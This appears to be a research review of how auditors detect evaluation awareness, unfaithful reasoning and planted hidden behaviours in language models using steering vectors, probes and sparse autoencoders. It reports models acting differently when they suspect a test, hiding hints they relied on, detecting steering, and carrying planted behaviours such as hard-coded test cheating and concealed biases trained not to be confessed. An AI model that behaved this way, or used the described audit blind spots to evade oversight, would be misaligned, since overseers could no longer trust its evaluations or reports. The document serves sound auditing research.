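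Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently than they would with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) traces the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper. The training text of models that finished pretraining before then can have included little that used the term, though text about testing people is common.

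Heidari and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task, once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Benchmark questions and real chats also differ in topic and style, so the AUROC may partly reflect those differences. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness of being evaluated.

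The researchers then steered four models and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how clearly the replies showed awareness. Steering towards awareness raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty replies. Steering away from awareness did little because the ratings were already close to zero, so the experiment provides little evidence that steering can suppress awareness, which is what auditors want it to do.

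The direction was already present in the Olmo models after pretraining, but the first stage of assistant training changed it considerably. The cosine similarity between the pretrained and later directions was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the larger one. Later stages barely changed the direction. Heidari and colleagues found that steering had more effect with each stage of training in the smaller model, but in the larger one it had the most effect on the pretrained version. A concept's frequency in pretraining text therefore only partly accounts for what a model has learned about it by the time a developer steers the model.

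In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) suppressed test awareness in three models with 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on passages in which a model's reasoning did or did not mention a possible test. They then built the probe's direction into 800 rows of the model's weights instead of adding it to the activations. In QwQ-32B, subtracting the direction reduced the share of replies with signs of test awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%, and adding it raised the share to 57.9%.

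The edits also changed how often the models carried out harmful requests, such as forging a transcript from a real university:

| Model | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% |

Abdelnabi and Salem interpret the result for Qwen3 as a sign that suspicion of a test had been holding back harmful behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the direction also contains some refusal, since passages that mentioned a test in the probe's training data often came with one. Subtracting the direction could then make Qwen3 more compliant regardless of what the model inferred about the test. But the same pattern was present in the other two models, whose compliance fell, so entanglement with refusal can't explain all the results.

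The same ambiguity affects audits of commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes tests that inhibit the model's representations of test awareness. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post, subtracting the test-awareness vector raised the model's measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%. The increase could show how the model behaves outside tests or be a side effect of subtracting the vector. Comparing this vector with others that cause the same KL divergence would help distinguish these explanations.

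Anthropic also ran such tests on Claude Opus 4.6 for deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against awareness of being tested made that model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with this steering, its misalignment rate was lower than the rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

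A model might also detect the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations. The best detected up to 95.5% of vectors for unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms. Because these models were trained for the task, the result does not show that ordinary models notice steering, but it does mean that auditors can't assume steering goes undetected. The trained models were also easier to steer on one set of factual questions, so detecting a vector did not help them resist it.

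### Admitting the use of a hint

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on another unusual target, getting models to acknowledge in their reasoning that they were given a hint. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Unsteered models often chose that answer without mentioning the hint.

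Steering models to acknowledge hints worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. The share of its replies that acknowledged a professor's hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU but by only 6 on the harder GPQA questions. Four ways of building the steering vector gave similar results. The accuracy of a probe for acknowledgement was unrelated to the size of the steering effect across four kinds of hint on GPQA.

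The side effects were fairly small. Accuracy fell by at most 7 points, and the share of repetitive or incoherent reasoning rose by 2 to 3 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether steering had just made the models attend more to the hints. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%. Among those answers, the share whose reasoning hid the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

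### What this implies for rare concepts

These studies compare different concepts, but none measures how often the concepts appear in pretraining text. "Dangerous" and "safe" are common words with no measurable linear accessibility in Gemma-2-2B, so a failure to steer is poor evidence that a concept is rare. Success in steering test awareness doesn't show that rarity has no effect on steering, because that concept may be a combination of common ones, such as exams, evaluators and pretending, and assistant training also shaped it.

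More direct evidence suggests that frequency matters. Merullo and colleagues could edit a model's answers about common facts more reliably than its answers about rare ones. Steering reduced toxicity on ToxiGen more in a model trained on some 4chan posts than in one trained without them. Steering vectors from very early checkpoints worked badly.

If rarity weakens a concept's representation, a steering vector made from few examples becomes even noisier. With three positives and 1,000 negatives, halving δ from 10 to 5 doubles the noise per unit of the concept from 1.8 units to 3.7. With 150 positives, the noise is only 0.3 and 0.6 units. More labels would therefore remove most of the noise, but they would not reduce spillover onto a neighbouring concept whose true direction overlaps. A weak concept that overlaps with others would probably have a narrower range of strengths between under-steering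 and over-steering.

A behaviour that the model hardly ever shows may also be difficult to steer because steering seems to work best when the model is already close to giving the desired reply. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying they didn't know an answer, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers had varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same one. An unusual deceptive strategy may have such a low initial probability that only very strong, damaging steering would produce it.

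Researchers could use Billa's prompt families to test whether a concept's frequency in training text affects how well it can be steered. They could count the concepts in an open corpus, add families with much rarer concepts, and compare the steering effects at equal KL divergence, with the same number of examples for each. They would first need to change the accessibility score, because it works only for single-token answers. Billa had to drop "mammal" and "inedible" from the Pythia tests because those models split the words into several tokens, and they would usually split the names of obscure chemicals or laboratory methods too.

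## Searching for rare concepts without labels

An auditor who doesn't know what might be hidden in a model has no examples for training a probe or computing a steering vector. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder. Its dictionary usually has directions for common concepts but often lacks them for rare ones, even when the model can clearly describe those concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

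A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first computes a strength f for each direction in a learned dictionary, and the second adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths to rebuild the activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction of length 1, eᵢ holds the weights that detect it, and b and cᵢ are constants. A direction and its detecting weights make up one dictionary entry. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average, over many tokens, of

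loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active entries, so only a few are active on any token. Auditors then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly to work out what it stands for, or have a language model do so.

Suppose a concept is present in a share p of tokens, and adds a component of length a along its own direction whenever it is present. Without an entry for the concept, the autoencoder misses that component, which adds p·a² to the average loss. With an entry, the best strength is a − λ/2, slightly too low because of the penalty, and the cost is p(λa − λ²/4). The entry therefore lowers the average loss by

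p(a − λ/2)²

With λ = 1 and a = 5, the saving is about 0.02 for a concept in one token in 1,000, and about 0.00000002 for a concept in one token in a billion. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the loss is lower with the common one, as in the competition between features in the toy networks. The saving is also smaller for weaker concepts. Halving a to 2.5 cuts it to a fifth, and when a is below λ/2, an entry doesn't lower the loss at any frequency. The calculation assumes that no other entry overlaps with the concept's direction. Overlapping entries can already rebuild part of the component, so a separate entry usually saves less.

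Rare concepts are also slow to learn, as they were in the toy networks. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) analysed the case where the strengths stay fixed while the directions change. Under plain gradient descent, if the most common concept is a million times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least a million times as long to learn as the fastest. For Adam, the optimiser that many autoencoders use, a similar analysis gives a minimum of about 1,000 times as long. Rarity can therefore slow learning in both the language model and the dictionary.

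Vafaii and colleagues designed a training rule for autoencoders that corrects for how often each dictionary entry is active. On artificial data with 16,384 known concepts, autoencoders trained with this rule detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than the other autoencoders they tried. On the real model Gemma-2-2B, their largest dictionary detected concepts with 78.9% accuracy using a single entry per concept, compared with 77.4% for another recent design. The Gemma tests did not measure rare concepts separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on artificial data carries over to real models.

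### Concept frequency and dictionary size

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) describes three dictionaries that Anthropic researchers trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, including some for lying, power-seeking and bioweapons. But they missed many concepts that Claude knew. Although Claude could list every London borough when asked, even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them.

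To find out what determines whether a concept gets an entry, the researchers chose 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They gave the model a prompt naming each example and took the five most active entries. A person then judged from automatic descriptions whether any of the five represented that concept. Elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had an entry, and those that appeared rarely did not. The larger dictionaries included rarer concepts.

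As a rule of thumb, a concept had a 50% chance of getting an entry when its frequency per token was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million live entries. A concept therefore had a 50% chance of getting an entry in that dictionary if it appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once per billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries. If 65% of its entries were also dead, it would need nearly three billion in total.

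Such a dictionary would also need a lot of text. If an entry takes 1,000 examples to learn, a concept that appears once per billion tokens requires a trillion tokens of activations. Also, not all the extra entries in a larger dictionary go to rare concepts. For example, the smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

Claude's training text and the dictionaries' training text were very similar mixtures, so the study can't show whether a missing entry for a rare element means that Claude represented it weakly, that the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it, or both. The borough results suggest that the dictionary is often the limit. So do the results for OLMo-7B, in which maps for factual relations became almost perfectly linear at about 1,000 co-occurrences, or one per 2 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb,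 a dictionary would need about 2 billion live entries to have a separate one for something that rare. The comparison is rough, because each name in a fact is more common than the pair, but it suggests that a model can have a usable linear representation of something far too rare to have its own entry in any of Anthropic's three dictionaries.

A concept without its own entry can still be identified from a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be represented by "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. An auditor who already had New York in mind could recognise it from those two entries, but one looking for an unknown sabotage strategy would see entries for code, testing and concealment, all of which are also active in much harmless text.

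### Missing from the dictionary or missing from the model

Artificial data can show how many concepts a dictionary misses even when each concept has its own direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations with 768 numbers, built from 16,384 such concepts, so a nonlinear code could not explain any failure. Its standard test uses dictionaries with 4,096 entries because dictionaries for real models also have fewer entries than there are concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats dictionaries of this size as learning roughly the 4,096 most frequent concepts, which would leave out the other 12,288 even though they are present in the activations.

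Even the entries a dictionary learns can be mediocre detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

A model can also lack the concept itself. Bal's toy network dropped ten of its 32 features, so no dictionary could have found those ten. An autoencoder with 128 entries learned a closely matching direction for each of the other 22, but for two of them the matching entry was never active when the feature was present. This happened because the network stored some features in opposite directions. One entry then matches both features in a pair, apart from the sign, but its ReLU lets it activate for only one of them. An auditor watching that entry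 would miss the other feature completely, though subtracting the entry's direction could still steer the network towards it.

Bal looked for 83 hand-written concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 small and found a close match for seven. A handful of entries were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. An auditor who picks the entry closest to a suspected danger could therefore be monitoring something else.

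Chance also affects which concepts an autoencoder learns, because autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different dictionary entries from the same activations. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined several autoencoders, trained either separately or in sequence, with each new one trained on the errors left by the previous ones. The combinations detected concepts better than one large autoencoder with the same total number of entries. Separate training runs therefore give an auditor a simple way to check whether a concept is missing from one run only by chance. They are less likely to help with a very rare concept, because its rarity makes every run likely to miss it.

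An auditor can check whether the model has a concept that the dictionary lacks by questioning the model about it, as with the London boroughs, or by writing examples and training a probe. Both checks require the auditor to have already thought of the concept.

### Retraining the dictionary on one subject

An auditor who knows the general area of a danger, but not the specific concept, can make the rare concept more common in the dictionary's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a way to do this, which they call a specialised sparse autoencoder. In their main test, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a general web corpus for related text. They then continued training an existing dictionary of 16,384 entries for the model Gemma-2b on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved.

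They compared several ways of searching. Keyword search worked fairly well on text like the starting sample, but poorly on physics questions in a different format. Searching by similarity of meaning did better on both. Re-ranking the results by how much each document would help the autoencoder rebuild the starting sample improved performance slightly more. Training repeatedly on the starting sample itself made the dictionary worse on the physics questions.

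To measure coverage of rare terms, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten vocabulary tokens that each entry's direction promoted most. They then calculated what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. For rare tokens, the share was significantly higher with the specialised dictionary than with one trained further on general web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. Results for toxic text were similar. The measure is indirect because an unusual strategy described in ordinary words has no rare token to count.

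The earlier rule of thumb shows why specialisation can help so much. Suppose a 2-trillion-token corpus mentions a laboratory method 2,000 times, or once per billion tokens. If a search collects 10 million tokens that contain half of those mentions, the method appears once per 10,000 tokens in the new training text. The rule suggests a dictionary with about 10,000 live entries for this text, instead of a billion for the full corpus.

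Within the chosen subject, some concepts are still much rarer than others. The researchers therefore also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log[(1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the autoencoder's loss on one of N examples, and t controls how much extra weight the examples with the highest loss get. As t approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 1.09, and the high-loss example gets 1% of the weight in training. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 5.4, and that example gets about 99% of the weight.

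In a small model trained on children's stories, a very large t reduced the dictionary's errors on rare tokens and its largest errors, but slightly raised its average error. In physics, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the dictionary captured as t increased. The entries also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as better for detecting concepts and worse for controlling them precisely. Garbled text can also produce a high loss because it is hard to rebuild, so a tilted loss could fill a dictionary with entries for noise if the retrieved text is dirty.

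The best-known result from this work is a 12.5-point gain in accuracy, but it came from the specialised dictionary without the tilted loss, and the concept was gender, which isn't rare. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of a 70-million-parameter model to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then switched off the dictionary entries that contributed most to predicting gender, and measured accuracy separately for male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the accuracy for whichever of these four groups had the lowest.

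| Dictionary | Entries switched off | Classifier also retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its entries | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The figure was 24.4% without any correction. With correction, specialisation raised it from 76.0% to 88.5%, but retraining the classifier reduced the advantage to half a percentage point. The gain was much larger with the cut dictionary, which better resembles the case of an auditor whose dictionary lacks the relevant entries. Five biographies were enough to retrieve the 8 million tokens for the specialised version. But the researchers also used labels to choose which entries to switch off, and an auditor searching for an unknown concept would have no labels.

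Muhamed and colleagues list the need for a starting sample as a limitation of specialisation. A sample of virology papers is easy to find and could reveal virology concepts the auditor had never heard of. It is less clear what to collect for an unknown deceptive strategy. Stories and reports about known forms of deception might help find related strategies, but would probably miss one that people have mostly discussed under another topic, such as office politics or software testing.

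### Dictionary entries compared with ordinary probes

Dictionary entries might still help once auditors have a few labels, because a probe that chooses among meaningful entries has fewer ways to go wrong than one that weighs thousands of raw numbers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then simulated a user who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data, once with the entry-based probes among the options and once without.

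The entry-based probes gave no meaningful average gain with two to 1,024 training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. They also did worse than plain logistic regression when researchers randomly flipped some training labels, and often when the test data differed from the training data. One entry for "living room" detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The entry responded to the English words, and the plain probe generalised better.

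Earlier work was more favourable to dictionaries, possibly because it compared them with weak baselines. On 19.6% of datasets, entry-based probes that used every token beat plain probes that used only the last token. When the plain probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Dictionary entries helped the researchers notice a flaw they had not been told to look for in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One entry, active mainly on punctuation, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. This is close to what an auditor wants from a dictionary, but running a plain probe over a large sample of other text exposed the same shortcut.

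The study varied label scarcity and class balance, but not how often concepts appeared in pretraining text. Dictionary entries would probably help even less with concepts that are rare in that text, because a probe can't select an entry that the dictionary never learned.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Auditors rarely know what they have missed, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The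 audit succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tool, which used a second language model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because their output described faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

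A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. It surfaced entries for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent found the bias in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one without the autoencoder. But the agent found it in 14 or 15 attempts with each of three other tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced an entry for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have followed up that lead, so the low success rates are partly due to the agent rather than the autoencoder.

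The set-up also limited what the dictionary could show, because the agent saw only the entries that were active on 50 general prompts, and some behaviours appeared only in particular contexts. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or altered activations helped the agent find this. When another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

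These behaviours were not rare in the models' later training, which included 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents for each. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops on its own. A rare strategy from pretraining could be harder to find than any of these 14 behaviours. But the behaviours combine familiar concepts, and in the regulation case the familiar parts were enough to guide the agent toward the right answer.

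### What a failed search can rule out

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks a concept when the search was more likely to find the concept if it was there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept, then finds no entry for it in the dictionary. If the dictionary has entries for 95% of comparable concepts that the model is known to represent, the chance falls to about 5%. With 60% coverage, the share of London boroughs in Anthropic's largest dictionary, it falls to 29%. With 5% coverage, which would be optimistic for a concept far below the dictionary's frequency limit, it falls only to 49%.

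Auditors can estimate the share of rare concepts that have entries in the dictionary by testing it on known concepts of similar frequency from the same field. For an obscure laboratory method, they could use other obscure but harmless methods that the model can describe correctly. If the dictionary has entries for few of these, the auditor can report finding no entry for the dangerous method, but not that the model has no information about it.

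A model can represent a concept without acting on it, so claims about behaviour need a separate test. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that finding a dictionary entry for lies does not show that the model lies. Auditors can test a method for finding hidden behaviours by planting several in copies of the same model and counting how many the audit finds. If it finds half of them, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 50% suspicion of a hidden behaviour to 33%. Repeating the audit with the same dictionary and prompts would lower it only slightly more, because the repeats would tend to miss the same things.
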